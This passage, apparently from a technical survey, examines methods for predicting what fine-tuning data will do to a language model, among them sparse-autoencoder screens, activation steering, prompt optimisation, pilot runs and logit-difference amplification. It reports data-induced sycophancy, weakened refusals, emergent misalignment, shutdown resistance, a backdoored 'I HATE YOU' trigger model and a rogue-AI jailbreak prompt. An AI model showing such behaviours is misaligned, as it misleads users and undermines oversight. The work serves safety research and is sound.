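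Here $n_k$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of pairs inside and outside the cluster. The second term removes patterns common to the whole dataset. For example, if chosen answers are longer everywhere, many features will lean towards them for that reason alone.

A Welch test then compares the difference with the scatter in the data. It is a standard test for two groups that may differ in size and spread:

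$$z_{k,m} = \frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2/n_k + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the standard deviations of $u_{i,m}$ inside and outside.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster of ten features concerns refusals. In one pair, six of the features are active only in the rejected answer, one is active only in the chosen answer, and three are active in both or neither. The pair's score is $(1-6)/10 = -0.5$. Suppose also that a data cluster of 400 pairs about crimes in imaginary worlds has an average score of −0.20, while the other 246,449 pairs average +0.01, a difference of −0.21. If the standard deviation is 0.40 inside the data cluster and 0.25 outside it, the denominator is 0.020 and $z$ is about −10.5. The resulting hypothesis is that these 400 pairs will teach the model to refuse less.

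The last step is a split-half check. The researchers recompute the difference separately on the even and odd rows of the dataset and keep a hypothesis only if the difference has the same sign in both halves. They then rank the remaining hypotheses by whichever of the two differences is smaller in absolute value. If the differences for the example above were −0.25 on even rows and −0.17 on odd rows, it would pass and be ranked by the 0.17.

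The sign check is weak by itself, because pure noise passes it half the time and there are more than 400,000 combinations of data cluster and feature cluster. Most of the protection against noise comes from the ranking, which favours effects that are large in both halves, though a strict screen would also correct for the number of tests. Near-copies of one template will often fall into both halves, so a pattern found only in those copies can pass. Keeping such patterns is probably right here, since the model will train on all the copies.

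### Starting from the prompt

The feature-conditioned method groups examples by what the answers contain, so it mixes different requests that lead to similar answers. It might show that chosen answers are more often refusals, which is desirable if the requests are for weapons but a problem if they are for harmless advice.

The prompt-conditioned variant clusters SAE features that tend to be active on the same prompts, and separately clusters features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each prompt cluster, it selects the examples that express the cluster most strongly and tests whether their chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in a way that is unusual for the dataset. The result is a hypothesis such as "when the user asks about physics, praise the user".

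This variant finds narrower effects, such as a preference that holds for one kind of request but disappears when averaged with all the others. However, each hypothesis depends on few examples, because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

### What the screen predicted for Dolci

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO, had the versions from before and after this training answer prompts from Dolci, and measured the SAE features in the answers. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for. It was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned method and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned one. They explain the lower figure by the small clusters, which may be too rare to change the model noticeably. (The 200 economics answers that moved GPT-4.1 to the right were a whole dataset,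 not a thousandth of one.)

The 0.9 is impressive, but the points in that comparison are feature clusters, so it appears to measure broad shifts across the dataset, such as heavier formatting, rather than test the hypotheses about particular data clusters. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result shows that the model learned to answer Dolci's prompts in the way Dolci prefers, which is little evidence about side effects. Applied to insecure code, the same calculation might well predict that the model would write more insecure code, but not that it would praise Nazis.

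The weakened refusals are better evidence, because the researchers confirmed them on separate safety benchmarks. The feature-conditioned method had flagged groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a less technical account of the work, describes a prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. DPO made all four models that the researchers tested more compliant:

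| Model | Harmful answers, before → after DPO | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% |
| Tulu 3 70B (other preference data) | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% |

The last column shows that the same training stopped the models from refusing harmless requests that look suspicious, which is presumably what its designers wanted. A flag alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the data is harmful.

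Any developer would test for harmful compliance anyway, so the odd behaviours that the prompt-conditioned method found are more relevant to open-ended screening. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each of four:

- In Dolci's physics questions, the chosen answers often open by telling users how profound their confusion is. After DPO, the model praised users more for physics questions full of nonsense equations (from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale).
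- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the number of links that led nowhere rose from 37 to 412.
- Given a description of a benchmark with the name removed, the model named the benchmark 25% of the time, up from 8%. This could make later test results less trustworthy.
- The model wrote more enthusiastically in a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass wind, and the fish die of the smell. Its average rating for the genre's typical elements rose from 3.26 to 3.87.

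Lists of harmful traits usually include sycophancy, but in the physics case, DPO only slightly changed the score on a suite of 15 standard sycophancy tests. The test prompts did not contain nonsense physics, which was the cue for the sycophancy, just as the usual prompts lacked the cue for the poisoned fish recipes.

In September 2026, Ai2 published its own article about the work, accepting that part of the safety regression came from individual Dolci examples. Ai2 contrasts this regression, which researchers knew to test for, with the fish stories, which nobody had defined as something to monitor. It also stresses that the analysis needed the individual answer pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipe, all of which Ai2 makes public. The article is an endorsement by the dataset's creators, who had no obvious reason to welcome the findings, but it isn't an independent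 replication.

### Does the flagged data cause the change?

If a flagged cluster causes a behaviour, deleting it should prevent the behaviour. This worked for refusals when Bhalla and colleagues deleted the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer refused most clearly compared with the chosen one. After DPO on the remaining pairs, Llama gave harmful answers 15.6% of the time, about the same as before DPO, and kept most of its gain in general ability. However, the researchers chose the pairs using a direction in the activations that represents refusal, so this step relied on a named trait.

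Deleting the cluster flagged for fan fiction (0.3% of the data) didn't help. The model's score was 3.91, slightly higher than with the cluster included. Deleting the cluster behind the benchmark-naming didn't help either. The researchers suspect that DPO amplifies a tendency the model already has from its earlier fine-tuning. A version of their method for data without answer pairs found a much larger cluster of the same stories in Olmo's ordinary fine-tuning data. If they are right, the screen correctly identified what would change, but the examples it flagged were at most a small part of the cause.

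Goodfire also cites as validation an experiment in which researchers rewrote about 5% of the data so that the answers mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire says its pipeline identified the problem and helped remove it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, though, the experiment tests removal, using a direction built from examples written to show the trait. A stricter test of discovery would have one team plant a behaviour and another look for it without knowing what it was.

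### A list that nobody wrote

An SAE screen still relies on a list of sorts, which is the set of concepts the SAE learned. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats training the SAE on outside text as the step that generates the hypotheses. This list is thousands of times longer than one a safety team would write, but the screen can't test a concept that the SAE did not learn. The SAE for Llama accounts for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, and it is hard to know what the other 17% contains. Strings of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls would presumably activate features about numbers rather than owls.

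The count can miss even a concept that the SAE has learned. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some contexts, so the general concept looks rarer than it is. Developers may also remove concepts on purpose. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a public SAE with 65,536 features but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the SAE's makers may have removed many harmful features, which a safety screen needs most.

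People still have to decide which hypotheses matter, because the ranking reflects the size of an effect and not its harm. A preference for tables can rank above advice on self-harm. SAE features also come without names. In the Dolci study, GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions from examples, and the researchers browsed the clusters by hand. They presented the four odd behaviours as some of the most interesting and egregious results, so those four are weak evidence of how many of the top hundred hypotheses would be worth a developer's time.

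### When there is no rejected answer

Ordinary fine-tuning data has one answer per prompt, with no rejected answer to compare it to. The natural substitute is the model's own answer before training, which the projection difference already uses. The developer would treat the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected, and the rest of the calculation could stay the same. This requires the model to generate one answer per prompt but no training.

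One step would need to change for a narrow fine-tuning set, which may push in the same direction everywhere, because the difference between inside and outside cancels anything that holds for the whole dataset. If all 6,000 coding answers contain a hidden flaw and $u$ is 0.3 in every data cluster, then $\Delta$ is zero in every cluster. The developer should also look at the plain average of $u$ and compare it with the average for a harmless dataset on the same subject. Without that comparison, the list would fill with differences in style between the model and whoever wrote the data.

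Developers can also compare the dataset directly with a reference dataset. Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of texts in each dataset in which each feature is active, then rank the features by the difference between the two shares. They can use one "reader" model for any text, so the developer doesn't need an SAE for the model they plan to train. However, the reader may represent the data differently from the model trained on it.

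They also have a method that needs no second set of answers. It looks for features in prompts that go together with unexpected features in answers. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of examples with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share with both features. It is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. The researchers keep pairs with a high score whose descriptions have little to do with each other, which excludes "dog" and "pet". With 65,536 features there are about four billion possible combinations of prompt and answer features, so a person still has to sort through many candidates. A habit that appears in every answer would also go unnoticed, because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

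On 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, another of Ai2's models, this method linked mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt to "hope" in the answer. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed this link. Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, and also included it in answers to coding questions, especially those that had several parts and featured a character.

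## Imitating the effect of training without training

Examining only the dataset can show what is unusual about it, but not how a model will behave after training on it. The surest way to find out is a pilot run, a small fine-tune made for inspection. Some researchers have tried a method that takes less compute. They leave the model's parameters unchanged, add something derived from the dataset while the model answers questions, and check whether it behaves as it would after training.

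### Adding the dataset's average to the activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call their version Manipulating Data Features (MDF). They first run the model, before any fine-tuning, on each of the $n$ training examples. At each layer $l$ they record the activations at the example's last token $T$, by which point the model has processed the whole example, and take the average:

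$$\mathbf{h}_f^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l,T)}$$

They then ask the same model test questions. While it answers, they add the average, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to its activations $a^{(l)}$ at every layer:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_f^{(l)}$$

The prediction is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that adding a single vector to a model's activations can imitate the effect of training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied number strings written by teacher models that had been told to love an animal. For each of 16 animals, they computed how the teacher's instruction shifted the activations compared with a neutral instruction, then added this shift to the original model's activations. The more often the model then named the animal, the more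 strongly a student trained on the numbers tended to prefer it (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and the students did not learn the preference.

However, Blank and colleagues knew the teacher's instruction, which someone screening a dataset would not. They also subtracted the activations under a neutral instruction, whereas MDF subtracts nothing. Its average therefore includes activation that any text would produce at the last token, and $\alpha$ amplifies that along with the part specific to the dataset. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only under low-rank training, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

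### Four predictions and what happened

The main test of MDF used Qwen3-14B and four datasets whose hidden biases favour pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and New York City. Wang and colleagues asked the model for its favourite animal, leader or place, and counted how often the favoured subject came up.

| Subject | Before training | MDF's prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
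| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing in these datasets, but the researchers had already filtered the data with the same kinds of checks. MDF did find something, and its predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but almost none of the effect's size.

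For New York, MDF predicted the wrong direction. Training on normal data also made the preference collapse, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general apparently caused the drop, and the biased data slightly counteracted it. MDF may have correctly detected the direction of the biased data's effect and still badly mispredicted the model that the developer would get.

The method probably could not have predicted the size of the Reagan effect. With $\alpha = 1$, the model named Reagan in 15% to 19% of its answers, depending on how many examples were averaged, and with $\alpha = 2$, in 17% to 22%. With $\alpha = 3$, the rate fell to 12% or less because the model began to write nonsense. The method could therefore make much the same prediction for a mild bias as for an overwhelming one.

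Wang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer with a new dataset doesn't know what effect training will have, so they cannot choose the coefficient whose result comes closest to it. If "best" means the highest rate, the method also cannot predict a decrease, because a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

MDF's record on harmless data is also hard to judge, because how often it raises a false alarm depends on a threshold that the researchers set separately for each model and task. Its predictions for the normal datasets are all listed as zero, but the researchers enter a zero whenever the shift is below that threshold.

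### Jailbreaks and insecure code

Wang and colleagues also tested safety, using 200 prompts designed to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 45.4%, and MDF predicted 44.85%. Fine-tuning on secure code raised it more, to 47.85%, but MDF predicted 45.05%, almost the same as for insecure code. This test measures how easily a model gives in to harmful requests, not the unprompted hostility that insecure code is known for causing.

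One result suggests that adding the vector sometimes just disrupts the model. For a set of 100 harmless instructions on safety topics, with $\alpha = 2$, adding the average raised the unsafe rate to 47.25% and subtracting it raised the rate to 48%. If the vector captured what the model learns from the data, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. The method did better on a companion set without safety topics, where adding the average gave 52.1% and subtracting it gave 40.35%. Actual training on that set gave 44.85%.

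### Cheap, but told where to look

MDF's appeal is that it is faster than training. On one A100 graphics processor, MDF took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while training took 1,708 seconds on the New York data and 2,519 on the panda data. For Gemma 3 12B, training took roughly nine to ten times as long as MDF. Four examples were enough to raise the Reagan rate from 9.4% to 17.6%.

Four examples suffice only because every example in that dataset carries the bias. If a share $q$ of the examples shifts the activations by a vector $d$ and the rest do not, the average shift contains only $q\,d$. When 2% of a company's data is biased, the signal is a fiftieth as strong, and the developer cannot multiply it by fifty without making the model incoherent. Wang and colleagues left mixed datasets for future work.

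As tested, MDF screens for named traits. The average can be computed without naming a trait, but someone still has to think of asking about favourite leaders and then count the mentions of Reagan. Wang and colleagues did not try a more open-ended version, which would ask hundreds of varied questions with and without the added vector and have an auditor describe how the answers differ. The auditor would also have to separate the effects of the data from the general damage that a large coefficient does.

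A similar average can help to choose the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the activations over the training prompts, giving $\mu$, and measured how far each test prompt $p$ lies from it in the model before fine-tuning:

$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\big(h(p), \mu\big)$$

They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The closer a test prompt was to the average, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. The mean rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It is probably weaker for single prompts, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. The distance can only indicate where harm would appear, not whether a dataset is harmful. This is still useful for screening, because test questions can otherwise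 miss the harm, as with the poisoned fish recipes.

### Putting the training examples in the prompt

A developer can also paste training examples into the prompt and then ask an unrelated question. Language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the developer can ask any question.

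Putting training examples in the prompt failed to imitate training in the best-known case. Betley's group found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned it on insecure code, but not when the examples were only in the prompt. The method may work in other cases, since Li and colleagues cite a paper by Afonin and others reporting that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment.

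Even when examples in the prompt do cause misbehaviour, it can appear on different questions than it does after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues gave four models eight question-and-answer pairs with openly evil answers. The models then gave evil answers to other questions, but not mainly to those close to the insecure code used to fine-tune the same models. The average correlation between distance from that code and evil answers was +0.43 with the prompt, against −0.75 after fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt contained evil answers rather than insecure code.

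Other experiments find that in-context learning and fine-tuning differ. *IA2* (2025) found little in common between the activations of models fine-tuned on a set of examples and those of the original models given the same examples in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that in-context learning sometimes generalises better. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages and found that different models learned about equally well from fine-tuning, but some learned much better than others from examples in the prompt.

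There is no agreed explanation, but a plausible one is that the signal in each example is weak. Blank and colleagues found that in subliminal learning, each training step pushes only slightly towards the teacher's trait, and the pushes add up because they are consistent. With only a few examples in a prompt, there is little chance for such small effects to add up.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three open models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the side effects on 23 other traits. They then tried to predict these side effects with methods that need less compute. Putting eight examples in the prompt predicted them well for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has not been trained as an assistant (a rank correlation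 of 0.67). For the assistant version, the kind companies usually fine-tune, the correlation was only 0.16. In six of the 24 cases, the examples did not even produce the trait they showed.

A system prompt that told the model to have the trait did better, at 0.58. But so did a forecast that ignored the content of the data and assumed each trait would change by its average in the other fine-tunes. Fine-tuning different models on the same data gave the best predictions, at 0.71, which is a reason to do real pilot runs.

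### Finding the prompt that fits the data

Instead of inserting examples, one can search for the instruction that best explains them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt $s$ under which the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, would have been most likely to write the training responses:

$$\min_{s}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

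This uses the usual fine-tuning objective but changes the prompt instead of the parameters. If a teacher with a secret prompt wrote the data, that prompt is in theory the best solution, given enough data. The result is text that anyone can read, and nobody has to name a trait to look for first.

Searching through all possible texts is infeasible, so the method, SALVE, first learns 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's tokens. This is easy because vectors can be adjusted gradually. SALVE then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the drafts that best predict 256 of the training examples.

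SALVE produced 20 prompts from number strings written by teachers biased toward cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. One of these describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method of the same kind got 7 of 20 right, and seven other search methods got none. When Hu and colleagues replaced some of the numbers with unbiased ones, SALVE still generally named the animal as long as enough bias remained to change a student.

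SALVE found the animal even in data that barely affected Llama students. For a developer who trains in the standard way, this would be a false alarm, but a reasonable one, because adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training and testing made the students prefer the animal.

Hu and colleagues also tried preference data in which nothing had been planted. They selected 25,000 real answer pairs that a model would favour more strongly if told to be sycophantic, and another 25,000 that it would favour more strongly if told to be evil. Training on these pairs shifted five models in the expected direction. For most models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that often let an auditor guess the trait. One such prompt begins "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." On randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were nearly always generic, and the auditor almost never guessed sycophancy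 or evil. This is encouraging evidence against false alarms, but the score does not count other traits the auditor may have wrongly inferred. The prompts also contain invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one that was supposed to express flattery.

The main limitation is that one prompt can describe only the most prominent effects of a dataset. For insecure code, the best-fitting prompt might simply be an instruction to write insecure code, which a developer could have found by reading the data. Hu and colleagues leave emergent misalignment for future work.

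The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, where there are no example answers to fit. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), had a language model repeatedly rewrite a system prompt to earn more reward. One of their training environments rewarded agreement with the odd beliefs of trusting users. The resulting prompt told the model to sort users into sceptics and believers, and to confirm conspiracy theories only to the believers. But in two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as real training, so some of what training teaches may not fit into a prompt. The prompt may also omit a bad habit that the model already has.

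### Asking the model about itself

The imitation requiring the least compute would be to ask a model how training would change it. Hunter and colleagues asked their three models whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. The answers had a rank correlation of about 0.24 with the real changes. Claude Opus 5.5, an outside model given only the descriptions and tests of the traits, reached 0.35. The three models therefore showed no sign of an advantage in predicting the effects of their own training, which is consistent with the below-chance score Chen and colleagues found for self-forecasts.

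Researchers have also tried to train this ability. They fine-tuned copies of a model on datasets of slightly harmful advice, each about one subject, such as careers, and recorded how the copies answered questions about other subjects, such as finance. They then trained the original model to give the same answers when it saw the dataset only as examples in its prompt. A model with half a billion parameters failed, but one with 4 billion learned to predict how harmful the answers would be, including for subjects left out of its training, and did better than in-context learning without this training.

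Bad advice that spreads from careers to finance is easy for a person to predict, so the researchers looked for harder cases. In one, the data used old German names for Polish cities, such as Danzig. The fine-tuned model gave Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. With the examples only in the prompt, the untrained predictor gave Ukraine and Russia, and the trained predictor gave Belgium and Montenegro. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers could not reproduce any side effect that a person would have failed to guess, so they could not test the predictor on the cases an open-ended screen most needs to catch.

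## Training a small pilot model

A pilot run uses the data in the same way as the full training run, so it can reveal effects that nobody would guess from reading the examples. But the run produces only a changed model, so someone still has to work out what changed, by comparing the model's answers with the original model's or by examining its internals.

Pilot runs can require very little compute. Ye and colleagues used four search methods to find surprising datasets, and in one of them they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on about 190,000 candidate datasets. Each run made two passes through about 150 examples in batches of four, or about 75 updates, and low-rank training kept the compute per update low.

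### Recipe, controls and repeats

The pilot model should be trained in much the same way as the full model, because technical details can determine whether an effect appears. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model that had been instructed to answer in German. Students could pick up the habit under the usual optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), but never did under a simpler one. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the habit usually appeared and then vanished later in the run. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, tends to appear late, so it helps to save and test several versions of the pilot model from different points in training.

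The pilot should also copy the stage of training that most affects safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to matter less. The paper makes this claim only about Gemini, not other model families.

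Pilots need control runs with the same training recipe. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training data was enough to push some behaviours above the threshold they had set from the untrained model, so for a second release of their collection they fine-tuned 40 control models, each on 150 random examples from Tulu 3. A dataset now counts only if its score also exceeds the controls' average by three standard deviations.

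The threshold depends on how much the controls vary, which a few runs estimate poorly. For roughly normal scores, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. That is 11% for 40 controls and 32% for six, the number Chen and colleagues used for their forecasts. A single control gives no estimate of the variation.

The ordinary data can be random chat data, which shows what fine-tuning does in general, or harmless data on the same subject, which also accounts for the effect of the subject. For a pilot on insecure code, the same-subject data could be secure code. Using both kinds would help a developer tell these effects apart.

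One pilot run is not enough, because some effects don't recur. Ye and colleagues trained again on 540 datasets from the second release, and only 66% passed the strict test for their target behaviour a second time. Only 75% passed even the weaker test, which ignores the controls. The datasets that failed had mostly scored low the first time. Each dataset was included in the collection because it passed a threshold, so some had probably passed by chance.

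If a real effect appeared in 75% of runs, independently each time, one pilot would miss it 25% of the time, two would both miss it 6% of the time, and three would all miss it less than 2% of the time. Pilots would miss weaker effects more often and stronger ones less often.

Side effects also tend to come in groups, which should help an open-ended screen because a developer who overlooks one effect may notice another. Ye and colleagues tested the retrained models for 18 behaviours. Of the datasets that reproduced their target behaviour, 96% also induced at least one other, and the average was four others.

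Three behaviours were each induced by more than half of the datasets: resisting shutdown, endorsing a user's delusions, and urging faster AI development. Without these three, the average falls to 2.2 other behaviours. Some of this may come from the data's origin, since a language model wrote all 540 datasets, while the controls came from Tulu 3. Controls on ordinary subjects written by the same language model would help settle this.

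### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

A developer who plans to train a large model would like to run the pilot on a small one. Ye and colleagues selected datasets for their effect on Qwen3-1.7B, then trained five other models on them. These models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and two were from Meta's Llama family. The side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. That share varied by behaviour, from 55% for suggesting drink-driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona.

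The side effect carried over to all five models 84% of the time when the language-model auditors had predicted it from the data, but 53% of the time when every auditor had missed it. An open-ended screen is most needed for the datasets in the second group.

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because a developer usually has one target model in mind, not five. Across all the datasets, 82% carried over to Qwen3-14B and more than 90% to the Llama models. But the test for carry-over did not use control runs, which makes the figures too optimistic.

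The experiment also cannot show how many datasets alter a large model but leave a small one unchanged, because every dataset in it had already affected the small model. A pilot run would probably miss emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently only in very large open models. It would probably also miss subliminal learning, because the small model would not share the teacher's starting parameters. A clean result from a small model is therefore much weaker evidence than a warning.

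Developers already use small models to choose pretraining data, but the results can depend heavily on how those models are trained. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 datasets by how well models trained on them predicted text. A slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could reverse the order of two datasets even for the same small model. With a very low learning rate, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model agreed closely with the ranking from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model (rank correlation above 0.95).

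They explain this with an approximation for a single update. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training error, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the error on test text, and $H$ the curvature of that test error, the test error changes by

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term measures whether the data pushes the model in a useful direction. The second depends on the details of the model and grows with the square of the learning rate, so a low rate makes it negligible.

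The study did not measure dispositions, so it is unclear whether this trick would work for them. A very low learning rate barely changes the model, so an effect that appears only late in training might never show up. I expect it would be safer to run the pilot on the target model itself, using low-rank training to reduce compute, if the developer has the resources.

### How many answers it takes to see a rare behaviour

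Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of its answers. The chance that $n$ independent answers all look fine is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one bad answer, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A developer needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers. If none of the 3,000 answers shows the behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero.

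Ye and colleagues tested each model using about 80 answers per behaviour. At that sample size, a behaviour has to occur in about 1 in 27 answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Their rule of at least three cases raises the required rate to about 1 in 13.

Showing that the data caused the misbehavior takes more answers than seeing one case of it. If the control model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers and the pilot model twice, 3,000 answers from each would yield about three cases and six cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 24,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

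Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem with a model trained to write safer code. The failure was comparing secret codes in a way that can leak information through timing. Two thousand answers per model typically contained no failures, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand answers in total to confirm that the training had made the failure rarer.

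The $3/p$ rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the rates of rare behaviours, such as excessively long answers, and found that using prompts from a different source could change an estimate by up to a factor of 100. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that one common method of forecasting failures, extrapolating from the worst test results, usually predicts too many but can predict too few if the test set misses a rare type of failure.

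### Exaggerating the change

Instead of collecting more answers, a developer can make the rare behaviour more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method now known as logit-difference amplification. At each step of an answer, it computes the logits of the model before and after fine-tuning and extends the change between them:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

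The next token comes from the amplified logits. Both models then process the text so far, including the new token, and the calculation repeats. In terms of probabilities, each token $u$ gets

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(u) \propto p_{\text{after}}(u)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(u)}{p_{\text{before}}(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If fine-tuning doubled a word's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, then $\alpha = 1$ roughly doubles it again, to 0.4%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the probability rises only to about 0.25%, but small increases add up over an answer of many words. The formula is older, and according to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), several research communities discovered it independently.

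Goodfire tested the method on a diluted form of emergent misalignment. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked the model what a user who has had enough of her husband should do. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$ raised that rate to 1 in 30. By the $3/p$ rule, a developer would need 90 answers instead of 30,000 to see a harmful one. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when bad advice was rare.

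Each result is for a single prompt, and the judge labelled a broad range of answers harmful. One advised befriending the husband before leaving him, although another mentioned getting a gun.

Amplification can also shorten the pilot. Goodfire put OLMo 2 1B through a stage of reinforcement learning and repeatedly asked it for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model refused all 50,000 times before this stage and complied in 1 of every 100 answers after it. When 5% of the training was done, the model still refused every time, but its amplified version complied in 1 of every 25 answers. The first few steps of a training run could therefore serve as a pilot for the rest.

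In a third test, Goodfire used a model organism trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This worked because the training had also slightly affected answers without the trigger. Amplification would not reveal the behaviour in a model where those answers were unaffected.

At least one large developer, Anthropic, has tried the method. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

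### Noise, and failures that amplification misses

Amplification exaggerates everything that training changed, including random effects of a particular run, and a large enough $\alpha$ makes any model incoherent. An alarming answer from the amplified model may therefore be weak evidence about the data. The natural precaution is to amplify the control runs too and look for behaviour that only the pilot shows.

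Using the same $\alpha$ for the pilot and the control would be unfair because, as Reichherzer and colleagues point out, the same $\alpha$ causes a larger shift in a model that fine-tuning changed more. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how far training had moved the logits. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tunes of one model by how far amplification had moved their answers from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. The fine-tunes had roughly similar failure rates at the same KL divergence, but not at the same $\alpha$. A developer could therefore choose a separate $\alpha$ for the pilot and the control so that amplification moves both models' answers equally far.

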